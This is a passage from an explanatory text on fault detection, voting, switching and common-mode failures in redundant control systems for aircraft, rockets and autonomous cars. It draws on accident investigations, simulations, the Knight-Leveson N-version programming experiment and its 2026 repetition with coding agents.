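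The simplest algorithm from Antonante and colleagues generalises this reasoning by searching for the smallest set of failures that would explain the syndrome. The example assumes, as they state, that the fusion module does not necessarily fail when one of its inputs is wrong. If the module gives most weight to the lidar, a lidar error will pass into the merged list. The lidar list and the merged list then both differ from the camera's, so the smallest set of failures contains only the camera detector, which is the only part that is right. The graph can include such dependencies only if the designer knows about them.

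What a disagreement reveals about the fault's location also depends on how reliable the tests are. An ideal test fails whenever anything it covers is faulty. A comparison of two outputs is not ideal, because it can pass when both are wrong in the same way. The weakest type of test that Antonante and colleagues define always passes when nothing is wrong, but may pass or fail when something is. They describe it as the easiest to build and use it in their experiments.

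They call a system κ-diagnosable if the tests can always identify up to κ failures. They prove that this holds only if no two different sets of up to κ failures can produce the same syndrome. With tests of the weakest type, a single failure may leave every test passing, which is also the syndrome of a healthy system, so these tests by themselves cannot guarantee that even one failure will be identified. They may still work well in practice, but experiments are needed to show that they do.

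Other versions of the method use probabilities. In the model called Noisy-OR, each failure that a test covers has its own chance of making the test fail, and so does a false alarm. Suppose a comparison of two detectors has a 90 percent chance of reacting to a failure in either one, and a 2 percent chance of a false alarm for each healthy one. The probability that the test passes is then

0.98 × 0.98 = 96 percent if both are healthy

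0.10 × 0.98 = 10 percent if one has failed

0.10 × 0.10 = 1 percent if both have failed.

The last line is reasonable if the detectors fail differently. If they fail in the same way, the comparison becomes more likely to pass, which is the opposite of what the model assumes. Other probability models within the framework could represent this, but they would need data on joint failures, which are rare. Antonante and colleagues nevertheless found Noisy-OR particularly effective in their experiments. They also trained graph neural networks, which learn from past cases how patterns of test results correspond to failures.

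They tested the methods on obstacle detection in Baidu's Apollo software, recreating several realistic failures in a driving simulator. Some of their algorithms identified failures more accurately than common baselines, and in realistic scenarios they gave enough notice to stop the car before an accident. Linking the tests across successive moments improved the results slightly. The computation typically took less than 5 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a moving car. The evidence comes from one software system in simulation and from failures the researchers chose. A designer can add an "unknown" failure to the list, but a method that learns from examples will have few examples of it.

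### XL Airways Germany flight 888T

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan in France for a check of its systems before a German airline returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand. *Information Sheet I*, from the French air accident investigation bureau (BEA), reports that two of its angle-of-attack sensors stopped moving in level flight at 32,000 feet and stayed in the same position for the rest of the flight. The crew later tested the aircraft's stall protection, lost control, and crashed into the sea. All seven people on board died.

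The detailed findings are in BEA's *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage (66)* (2010), which Albright (2016) reproduces in part. Three days before the flight, someone rinsed dust off the fuselage with water without covering the sensors. Water entered sensors 1 and 2 and froze during the cruise, and both sensors stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. The aircraft's monitoring gave the crew no warning. The stall warning later sounded at close to the correct angle, which shows that sensor 3 was still working.

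If sensor 3 had read 12 degrees as the aircraft slowed down, it would have differed from the other two by about 8 degrees, while they differed from each other by only 0.4. A fault in sensor 3 would produce the same pattern, so a majority rule would have rejected the only correct reading. BEA found that the stall protection became inoperative because the other two sensors were blocked almost simultaneously at nearly identical angles. Rejecting sensor 3 would have that effect.

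The rule is reasonable if sensors fail independently. If each one sticks once in 100,000 hours, a fault in sensor 3 is 100,000 times as likely in a given hour as separate faults in sensors 1 and 2. One careless rinse made the double fault far more likely than that. Comparing three sensors can locate a single fault, but not the two that occurred here.

The crew let the speed fall to 99 knots at about 3,000 feet while they waited for the protection to act, although Airbus's manual for such flights specifies 14,000 feet for the check. When the stall warning sounded, the captain applied full thrust, but the horizontal stabiliser had moved to its full nose-up position, and the crew lost control. The undetected fault was only part of the cause. BEA attributes the accident to the loss of control after this improvised test, in which the stuck sensors prevented the protection from working.

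Other evidence on board pointed to the fault. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. Comparing the two amounts to checking a parity relation. In steady flight, lift equals weight, and with the flaps fixed, lift is roughly proportional to v² × α, where α is the angle of attack measured from the angle that gives no lift. If the sensor's reading of α stays the same while the speed halves, the estimated weight falls to a quarter, although the aircraft has burned little fuel. The two weights diverged, and the aircraft displayed the message CHECK GW, for gross weight. The crew did not notice the message, which did not mention a sensor.

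A check for frozen data could have located the fault more directly, because the readings of sensors 1 and 2 stayed constant through a descent and a large loss of speed. The check would have to avoid false alarms in steady cruise, when a healthy sensor's angle-of-attack reading also barely changes.

In a similar later case, the crew of an Airbus A321 registered D-AIDP recovered from an uncommanded descent. According to the security company Pen Test Partners, two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors had stuck at the same wrong reading, and the voting algorithm discarded the valid reading from the third. The aircraft's fault display listed sensor 3 as faulty. Technicians on the ground suggested that the crew look up the angle-of-attack values and, if necessary, switch off the air data unit for that sensor. Switching it off had no effect, and after reviewing the values, the technicians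 suspected that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen.

A US Department of Transportation rule required airlines to fit A320-family aircraft with elevator and aileron computers that better detect blocked angle-of-attack sensors, including several blocked at once. In response to reports of multiple blockages, the department later issued another directive requiring new software for these computers or upgraded units.

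## What the system does once the controllers disagree

The car or aircraft is still moving when the monitor signals a disagreement, so something has to control it. The best response depends on what is known about the fault from the diagnosis and whether the vehicle can stop safely.

### Shutting down, dropping a channel or taking the middle value

If two controllers disagree and there is no way to tell which is wrong, the machine can shut down both and hand over to another pair. Airbus computers work this way. *Methods and Systems for Compensating for Common Failures in Fail Operational Systems* (Egnor, Zbrozek and Schultz, 2015), Google's patent US 9,195,232, describes a similar arrangement for cars. Each pair of controllers compares its own results and, if they disagree, switches itself off and leaves control to the others.

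Shutting down a pair of controllers when they disagree works badly if the cause lies outside them. Fog can make healthy controllers disagree, so the first pair may shut down and the second may follow moments later. The car would then have no controller, even though no part is broken.

If the diagnosis has identified one faulty channel, the machine can drop it and keep the rest. In a three-channel system, this leaves two channels, which can detect the next fault but cannot outvote the faulty channel. A wrong diagnosis is worse, because the machine discards a healthy channel and keeps a faulty one. This happened on an Airbus A321 when its voting algorithm rejected the only valid angle-of-attack reading.

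With three channels, the machine can also take the middle value without identifying the fault, as the F-8 did with its sensor readings. As long as two channels are healthy, the middle value lies within the range of their orders. Two channels don't offer this protection. If their elevator orders are 5 and 12 degrees, the average is 8.5, which is wrong whichever channel is right.

Taking the middle value is dangerous when several different answers are correct. Suppose a car is approaching the crate from the earlier example at 10 metres per second, and its three channels produce different plans. Two keep that speed, one passing the crate on the left and the other on the right, while the third stays on the centre line and stops. All three plans are safe. If the voter takes the middle position and the middle speed separately, the car stays on the centre line at 10 metres per second and hits the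 crate. A voter that handles plans should therefore select one whole plan.

### Comparing the arrangements

Suppose each channel fails during a drive with probability 0.01, independently of the others. A compared pair needs both channels to work, so it loses service with probability

1 − 0.99² = 0.0199.

A two-of-three vote fails only if at least two channels fail:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0003.

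The pair loses service about twice as often as a single channel, but a wrong order gets past the comparison only if both channels fail in the same way, which has a probability of at most 0.01² = 0.0001. The table assumes the worst case, in which channels that fail together always give the same wrong order.

| Arrangement | No correct order gets through | A wrong order gets through |
|---|---|---|
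| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Compared pair | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Two-of-three vote | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Two compared pairs, one in reserve | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

A pair of controllers suits a machine that can stop safely, such as a slow delivery robot. An aircraft in flight cannot stop safely, so it needs one of the bottom two arrangements.

All these figures hold only if the channels fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that affects every channel at once. That cause alone makes the vote fail with probability 0.001, and the vote's total probability of failure rises to about 0.0012, four times the original figure. The probability that both halves of a pair are wrong rises elevenfold, to 0.0011. Adding more channels of the same kind can't bring either figure below 0.001.

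### Braking, stopping and calling a person

If one channel orders braking for a pedestrian and the other does not, the car can follow the more cautious output and brake. This is the right choice if the pedestrian is real, but after a false detection the car may brake hard on an open road for no reason.

Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres per second brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, slowing at 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit of its tyres. A driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first while travelling 12 metres per second faster. If the first car had braked at only 2 metres per second squared, the driver behind could have avoided a collision by braking at 3 metres per second squared.

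Gentle braking can also give the system time to resolve the disagreement. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews planners that make a plan for each of several possible futures, such as one in which another car cuts in and one in which it doesn't. The plans share their first actions and separate only when it becomes clear which future is happening.

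The same approach could help when two channels disagree about a pedestrian 45 metres ahead. At 20 metres per second, an emergency stop takes 25 metres, so the car can wait at most one second before braking, which would leave no margin. If it instead brakes at 2 metres per second squared during that second, it slows to 18 metres per second and has 26 metres left, of which it needs only about 20 to stop. If the detection was false, the car has slowed by only 2 metres per second.

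Zheng and colleagues point out that a fallback comes too late once the vehicle has reached a state from which no action can prevent a failure. But planning for the worst case can lead to the frozen robot problem, in which no movement seems safe enough and the vehicle stays where it is. Taking the most cautious output of several channels makes this more likely, because a ghost obstacle in any one channel is enough to keep the vehicle from moving.

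A controlled stop is the usual last resort, but it is not safe everywhere. *The Safety Shell* gives the examples of a motorway's fast lane and a railway crossing. A fallback that can only brake is therefore unsuitable for some roads, however reliable it is.

The machine can also alert a person. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2020) analyses a BMW system that asks the driver to take over after a failure. If the driver does not respond within a set time, the car performs an emergency manoeuvre such as slowing down. If a driver needs ten seconds to take over at 25 metres per second, the car covers 250 metres by itself, so the alert can't replace a working fallback. A driverless car has nobody on board to alert, but a remote operator could help once the car has stopped, for instance by judging whether a reported object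 is real.

### Switching to the safer channel

Daruma, the design by Fu and colleagues, switches to another channel instead of stopping. It tests each channel's plan in the other channels' world models, combines the results with ordinary fault detection, and gives each channel a safety score. An arbiter then gives control of the car to a channel that is safe enough, taking comfort and efficiency into account.

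The channel in control can change even if no part is broken. If the usual channel misses a cyclist but another detects the cyclist and plans to slow down, that other channel takes over and the journey continues. If every channel has the same weakness, Daruma has to brake hard or hand over to a person. A poor channel can also make the system worse, for example by reporting objects that aren't there. Fu and colleagues proposed both the switching and the cross-checks without testing them.

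*The Safety Shell*, by a team that overlaps with Daruma's, develops a switching rule and tests it in simulation. The rule uses the last safe intervention time, which is how long the car can follow its current plan before it must begin an emergency manoeuvre. For the pedestrian 45 metres ahead, that time is one second.

After the first sign of danger, the arbiter waits before switching channels, because the channel in control may correct its plan or another channel may stop reporting an object that isn't there. In the simulations, the second channel became eligible to take over when 1.5 seconds remained, and the third when 1.0 second remained. The new channel's plan also had to be safe for at least 1.9 seconds. If no channel qualified by the time 0.4 seconds remained, the car began emergency braking.

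The later a car starts braking, the harder it must brake to stop at the same point. From 20 m/s, a car braking at a moderate 3.5 m/s² must start 1.6 seconds earlier than one braking at 8 m/s².

In the test mentioned earlier, where two channels placed a pedestrian at different distances from the road, the first channel was wrong. It kept control while 1.6 seconds remained. A tenth of a second later, it still had not corrected its plan, so the second channel took over and drove on safely.

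### Which simulated cars stopped, continued or collided

The researchers compared six arrangements in ten tests, at speeds from 8 to 25 metres per second. A single channel with no checks served as the baseline. The others were:

- a monitor-actuator design, in which a second world model checks the main channel's plan and triggers emergency braking;
- a fused design, which plans only through space that both of its perception systems report as free;
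- an RSS design, which has three world models but one planner, and overrides commands that break the distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety;
- the Safety Shell with two complete channels;
- the Safety Shell with three, the third limited to 50 kilometres per hour.

The tests included a missed pedestrian, a missed oncoming car, pedestrians detected in the wrong place, a wrong prediction about a merging vehicle, dangerous plans and ghosts (detected objects that don't exist). The table covers the tests with missed or misplaced objects and one test in which a ghost pedestrian in the lane affected only the second channel.

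| Arrangement | Object error in channel 1 | Same error in channels 1 and 2 | Ghost in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | Always collided | Always collided | Unaffected |
| Monitor-actuator | Stopped | Always collided | Stopped, braking at 8 m/s² |
| Fused | Continued | Always collided | Continued, braking at 0.6 m/s² |
| RSS | Avoided collisions, but could not pass the pedestrian in its lane | Same as for channel 1 alone | Did not reach its goal, braking at 8 m/s² |
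| Safety Shell, two channels | Continued | Always collided | Continued, braking at 0.2 m/s² |
| Safety Shell, three channels | Continued | Continued | Continued, braking at 0.2 m/s² |

The middle column shows that the two-channel Safety Shell was no safer than the monitor-actuator design when both world models contained the same error, because neither channel detected any danger to trigger a switch. The two arrangements that avoided the collisions had a third world model, which the researchers left free of the error. A healthy third channel therefore helps, but the researchers did not test how often a real one would be healthy when the other two fail.

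A shared planning error did less harm. When both channels made dangerous plans but had correct world models, every arrangement except the single channel detected the danger and avoided a collision.

In another test, the first channel missed a pedestrian and the second missed a car in the next lane, so each channel's plan looked dangerous in the other's world model. The two-channel Safety Shell braked hard, let the car pass and then overtook the pedestrian. The fused design combined the two views and drove past more smoothly.

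Some of the differences in service come from how the researchers set up the comparison. With their monitor-actuator design, the vehicle never resumed its journey after an intervention, although they acknowledge that a designer could add this ability. They also chose the errors and developed the Safety Shell themselves, and they warn against generalising the results to all driving. The simulations show how each arrangement responds to a given error, but not how many collisions it would prevent on real roads.

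### When one fault affects every controller

Switching to another pair of controllers does not help if both pairs run the same faulty program. Egnor and colleagues therefore add a separate safety controller that runs different logic. When the system detects a fault common to the main controllers, it transfers control to the safety controller and can reset the others. The safety controller must at least be able to brake, and it can adjust the braking force to the car's speed. It may also take over all driving functions.

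The system still has to detect the common fault. Each controller tests itself and has to restart a watchdog timer regularly. If its program hangs, the timer runs out and triggers the handover. The watchdog doesn't detect a program that restarts the timer on schedule but issues the wrong steering order, and comparing the controllers doesn't reveal the error if they all issue the same wrong order. The safety controller then stays idle unless another check catches the error.

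Systems that use different logic can also share an assumption. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, neither the main controller's model nor the safety filter's includes an icy road, so both may plan to brake harder than the tyres allow.

### Faults in the monitor, the switch and the fallback

The parts that respond to a fault can also fail. A monitor stuck on "disagree" shuts down healthy channels, which somebody will soon notice, but one stuck on "agree" is a hidden failure of the kind Airbus looks for with self-tests at power-up.

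A switch that every channel depends on can cancel most of the benefit of redundancy. If the switch fails with probability 0.001, the two-of-three arrangement has a total failure probability of about 0.0013. The switch accounts for more than three-quarters of that total, so better channels would hardly reduce it.

BMW's system spreads its switching logic across several control units instead of relying on a single central switch. It has a nominal channel and a fallback channel, each with its own steering and brakes. Only the nominal channel can drive the motor, because losing propulsion is safe. After a failure, the system has 200 milliseconds to activate a working fallback. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 5 metres in that time.

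Schmid and colleagues tested this logic by model checking, in which a program works through the states that a model of the system can reach. The model had seven interacting parts with more than 6,000 possible combinations of states. They checked 48 single failures and all 2,256 ordered pairs of them. In one case, the logic activated two operating modes at once when a communication link recovered at a particular moment. This failure, which the researchers describe as theoretical, came from the mechanism meant to handle failures.

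They found no unspecified behaviour apart from this case. Their model treats failures of the architecture as a loss of communication, so the result does not cover a channel that keeps communicating but plans a dangerous path. The result also does not show that the fallback channel drives well once it has control.

### Keeping a failed channel out or letting it return

Latching a fault means keeping the channel that triggered the alarm out even after the symptoms disappear. The BMW specification forbids any return from a fallback mode to normal operation, because an intermittent fault could otherwise make the system switch back and forth. For example, if a fault lasts one second and recurs every ten seconds, and the channel returns after two healthy seconds, control switches between channels twelve times a minute.

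If a two-of-three system latches on a false alarm, it permanently drops a healthy channel and becomes a compared pair, which raises its chance of losing service from 0.0003 to 0.0199. Keeping a faulty channel in the vote instead risks a wrong order, because a second channel failing in the same way would give that order a majority.

Egnor and colleagues allow the main controllers to resume control after a reset. A reset can clear a flipped bit but does not remove a bug, so a controller may fail again as soon as it returns if the input that triggered the bug is still present.

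Latching suits broken hardware better than perception errors. A network that misses a cyclist in low sun may be the best channel a minute later, and a car that permanently excluded a channel after each such error would soon have none left. *The Safety Shell* therefore lets a channel return once its plan is safe again. If the channel in control is also safe, the preferred channel cannot take over until at least two seconds after the last switch.

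The Safety Shell can also make a channel less preferred each time its plan falls below the required level of safety. The researchers turned this function off in their simulations because the scenarios were too short for it to matter, so they did not test how well it handles a channel that fails repeatedly.

Before a returning channel regains control, the monitor could compare its output with that of the active channel. But agreement is evidence only about the conditions in which it occurs. A camera channel that failed in low sun may agree with the active channel while the car is in a tunnel, then fail again at the exit.

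## Why independently built programs fail on the same inputs

In experiments, separately written programs have failed together much more often than chance predicts, even when the programmers never discussed the work. When both channels are wrong in the same way, comparing them does not detect the failure. These missed detections would hardly matter if channels failed together only by chance, because two rare failures rarely coincide.

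### Shared errors cancel in the difference

Suppose two channels compute a car's steering order. The correct order is u, and both channels have the same error c, perhaps because they use the same inaccurate map. Each also has an error of its own, e₁ or e₂. The difference between the two orders is

(u + c + e₁) − (u + c + e₂) = e₁ − e₂.

The shared error has cancelled out, so the monitor gets the same result whether c is 0 or 10 degrees.

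Often the channels share only part of their errors. Let each channel's total error have a standard deviation of s, and let r be the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the difference, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r).

As r rises, the difference shrinks, but each channel's error stays the same size. The values in the table are for a difference threshold of 3 degrees and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 degrees.

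| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that the orders differ by more than 3° | Chance that a given channel is wrong by more than 3° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83° | 29% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 2.00° | 13% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 0.89° | 0.08% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 0.28° | Practically zero | 13% |

When a monitor raises no alarm, the channels may therefore be accurate, or they may be making the same errors. In the earlier steering example, s was 0.5 degrees and the errors were unrelated. The difference has the same standard deviation if s is 2 degrees and r is 0.94. An engineer who has only the recorded differences can't tell these cases apart, although the errors are four times as large in the second.

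### The beta-factor model

Safety engineers often use a similar idea for failures. The beta-factor model assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from causes that make every channel fail at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each channel fails with probability p, both fail with a probability of about

βp + [(1 − β)p]².

The earlier example in which a tenth of each channel's failures had a shared cause was a beta-factor model with β = 0.1. If each channel's failure probability p is 1 in 1,000, this β gives a joint failure probability of about 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the 1 in a million expected if the channels failed independently.

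Suppose better parts make each channel ten times as reliable. Joint failures would become 100 times rarer if the channels failed independently, but with β still at 0.1 they become only ten times rarer, because the dominant term, βp, shrinks only in proportion to p. Lowering β by removing shared causes would then reduce joint failures more than improving the channels further.

Engineers can estimate β for hardware from failure records or from how well the design separates the channels. For a design fault in identical copies that receive identical inputs, β is 1 because every copy fails when one does.

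### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference units, which measured its attitude and motion. The units had identical hardware and software, and one ran as a spare for the other.

Part of the program in the Ariane 5's guidance units came from the Ariane 4. That code converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold values above 32,767. The number had always been small enough on the Ariane 4, but the Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster, and the conversion failed. The spare unit shut down, and the active unit failed in the same way within about a tenth of a second.

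The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces began to tear it apart. The calculation that caused the failure served no purpose after lift-off.

Both units had detected the error. The designers had planned for random hardware failures, where it makes sense to shut down one unit and use the other. Comparing the two units' outputs would not have saved the flight either, because no working unit was left to switch to.

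### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down without a command while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) account, reproduced on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025), gives an altitude loss of about 100 feet and 22 minor injuries.

According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, which relies on preliminary US information, the aircraft pitched down for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The pitch-down probably happened during a switchover between elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). The airline's defect report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, records a pitch fault in ELAC 2, which technicians replaced.

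Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that about 6,000 A320 jets were affected. European regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify every affected ELAC before the aircraft's next flight, except for short flights without passengers to reach a repair site. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) contains the matching US order.

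The official documents differ on the cause. Airbus names solar radiation, whereas the NTSB account calls a concern about the ELAC's software design a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, also calls an ELAC malfunction a possible contributing factor. Neither document mentions radiation. The explanations may be compatible, since a particle can flip a bit in memory and the software then determines whether the flipped bit does harm.

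None of these documents explains why the comparison between the ELAC's command and monitoring channels did not prevent the pitch-down. The comparison may have detected the fault only after the elevator had moved during the confirmation time. The corrupted data may also have reached both channels, or the switchover itself may have moved the elevator. The fault message for ELAC 2 shows that the aircraft detected a problem, but not which of these happened. The NTSB was still investigating when it wrote its account.

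Flight 1230 is an example of a weakness that identical copies share, but it is not a known coincident failure because the documents contain no report that both ELACs failed. EASA's directive covers one version of the computer, L104. In it, EASA warns that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. A particle is unlikely to strike both ELACs at the same moment, but replacing one L104 with another leaves the weakness in place, so the remedy was to install a different version.

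### Inputs that are difficult for everyone

N-version programming applies diverse redundancy to software. Separate teams write several programs, or versions, from the same specification, and the machine takes a majority vote on their results. Its supporters hoped that teams working separately would make unrelated mistakes. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a probability model that explains why separate work is not enough. Bishop (1995) summarises the idea in *Review of Software Design Diversity* by saying that failures will coincide if some inputs are more likely than others to expose mistakes.

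Suppose we pick a program at random from all those that competent teams might write, and let θ(x) be the probability that it fails on input x. θ is high for inputs that many programmers handle wrongly. The average of θ over all the inputs the machine will receive is p, the failure probability of a typical program.

Two teams that work separately make independent mistakes, so both programs fail on a particular input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

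P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + Var(θ).

The last step follows from the definition of variance, which is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. A variance is never negative, so the probability of joint failure is at least p², the value predicted under independence. It equals p² only if all inputs are equally difficult.

Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard and programs fail on them at a rate of 0.1, while the rate on all other inputs is 0.0001. Then

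p = 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.0011

P(both fail) = 0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001² = 0.0001.

If the failures were independent, both programs would fail on about 1.2 inputs in a million. The model gives about 100 in a million, which is 83 times as many.

When program A fails, the chance that the input is a hard one rises to 91 percent, and program B fails on one hard input in ten. B therefore has about a 9 percent chance of failing too, compared with 0.11 percent for an input chosen at random. In the beta-factor model, β is about 0.09, although no single cause disables both programs.

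A majority vote among three such programs fails about four times less often than one program. If their failures were independent, it would fail 300 times less often. Making the programs better on easy inputs would barely help, because even if they never failed on those, the joint failure rate would stay at about 100 in a million.

### Teams with different difficulties

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different development methods and may therefore find different inputs difficult. If θ_A and θ_B are the failure probabilities for the two methods, then

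P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, joint failures can be rarer than they would be if the programs failed independently.

If the failure rates stay the same as before, but the 1 percent of inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, and vice versa, both programs fail on about 0.2 inputs in a million. That is a sixth of the rate expected if their failures were independent. A designer would need to find two methods whose hard inputs don't overlap, and choosing different programming languages may not be enough. In the experiments Bishop reviews, the choice of language had little effect on the number of common faults.

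Bishop describes a case in which some faults never caused failures together. In the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program for protecting a nuclear reactor. In a follow-up, researchers switched individual faults on and measured how often each pair of faults caused a joint failure. They divided this rate by the independent prediction to get a dependency factor,

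D = P(both fail) / (P(A fails) × P(B fails)).

D is 1 for independent failures. The measured values ranged from far below 1 to far above it. In the pairs with very low values, one fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so no input could trigger both.

Most of the pairs with high values came from problems in the specification, but some involved faults with little or nothing in common. Bishop traces these to error masking. Suppose a program reports danger if any one of several conditions is true. If it wrongly finds one condition true, its output is still correct whenever another condition really is true, so the error is visible only when all the conditions should be false.

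Let program A compute one condition wrongly with probability a, and let program B independently compute another wrongly with probability b. If all conditions should be false on a fraction P₀ of inputs, then A fails visibly at a rate of aP₀, B at a rate of bP₀, and both together at a rate of abP₀. The dependency factor is

abP₀ / (aP₀ × bP₀) = 1/P₀.

If P₀ is 1 percent, the programs fail together 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, however rare or unrelated the original errors are. The logic that both programs must implement causes the correlation, so hiring more diverse programmers would not remove it.

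### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the project with each other. Each program reads simulated radar data and checks 15 conditions, such as whether a group of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

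Every program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers used different tests for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. Each program produced 241 true-or-false results per input, and a mistake in any of them counted as a failure.

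The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. The excess is about 100 standard deviations. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Distance between the programmers did not prevent shared faults. Every common fault the researchers had analysed by then involved programs from both universities. The participant with the most real-time programming experience, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

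Many of the shared mistakes concerned geometry. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer overlooked one of these two cases. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input that made the second fail.

Four programs also shared the mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but cosines barely change near 0 degrees, so rounding can make two different angles look equal. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight inputs. Programs that share a mistake do not always fail together, because the surrounding code also affects which inputs trigger it.

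About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common misconceptions. Figures in Bishop's review fit this explanation. In an experiment on reactor protection, 12 of the 104 faults found came from the specification, as did 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had improved the programs, but the remaining faults were more likely to have a common source.

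Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the problem they studied. Their programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Bishop adds that the task contains many conditions joined by OR, so error masking may make it something of a worst case.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avižienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students did not accept Knight and Leveson's experiment as a fair test. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

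The critics argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study, in which teams wrote a flight control program in six languages and identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had counted identical faults but not reported whether failures coincided. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, as error masking shows.

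The two sides also disagreed about what makes programs diverse. The critics considered the launch task too small because its specification had 6 pages, while the one for the flight control program had 64. Knight and Leveson answered that their specification was short because it left the choice of algorithms to the programmers. The longer one prescribed many of the algorithms and intermediate results, which made the programs more alike. The critics had acknowledged in their own report that parts of their specification limited diversity.

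A third objection, from one critic, is that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the errors are similar, so counting every joint failure exaggerates the danger. This matters for a steering angle, but less for a true-or-false result, where two wrong answers are always the same. Knight and Leveson repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 results and got the same outcome. They also reject counting a system as successful if it produces no result when one is needed.

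The strongest support for Knight and Leveson came from a NASA study of 20 programs, which also found that failures were not independent. One of the critics took part in the study, and its development method resembled the one the critics recommended.

In both experiments, groups of versions still failed less often on average than single versions. In Knight and Leveson's data, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a group of three, an improvement of about 17 times. For the NASA programs, Knight and Leveson's figures imply a 30-fold improvement, while Bishop cites an unbiased estimate of only four-fold.

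Les Hatton later defended N-version programming, arguing that several versions can bring useful gains even if their failures are correlated. The disagreement is then about whether a designer who can afford three programs should instead spend the same amount on testing and checking one. Knight and Leveson complain that hardly any of the experiments had made this comparison.

In Bishop's calculations, the benefit of redundancy depends on the quality of the programs. If each program is free of faults with probability q, a group of three has a fault-free majority with probability q²(3 − 2q). At q = 0.5 this is also 0.5, so three programs are no better than one by this measure. At q = 0.9, the risk of not having a fault-free majority is 2.8 percent, compared with a 10 percent risk that a single program is faulty. For a compared pair, the risk that both programs are faulty is 1 percent.

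These figures are based on the assumptions that each program's chance of being faulty is independent of the others' and that every faulty majority causes a failure, although the faults may affect different inputs. Even so, they show that voting cannot make up for poor programs and helps most when each program is likely to be correct.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs by themselves, have made extra versions much cheaper to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five agent systems running 23 models. The agents wrote 69 programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Forty-eight passed the 200 entry tests, and the researchers ran those 48 on a million random inputs.

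At least two programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Writing the programs in different languages did not prevent shared failures. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the faults involved two conditions about fitting three points inside a circle. The specification requires checking the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the radius limit is 8, the points fit, but a program with this fault returns the opposite result.

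The specification is clear on this point, so the fault comes from a shared misunderstanding of geometry, much like those of the students in 1986. Two other conditions exposed an ambiguity in the specification. Learned controllers may also share errors if their models are trained on overlapping data.

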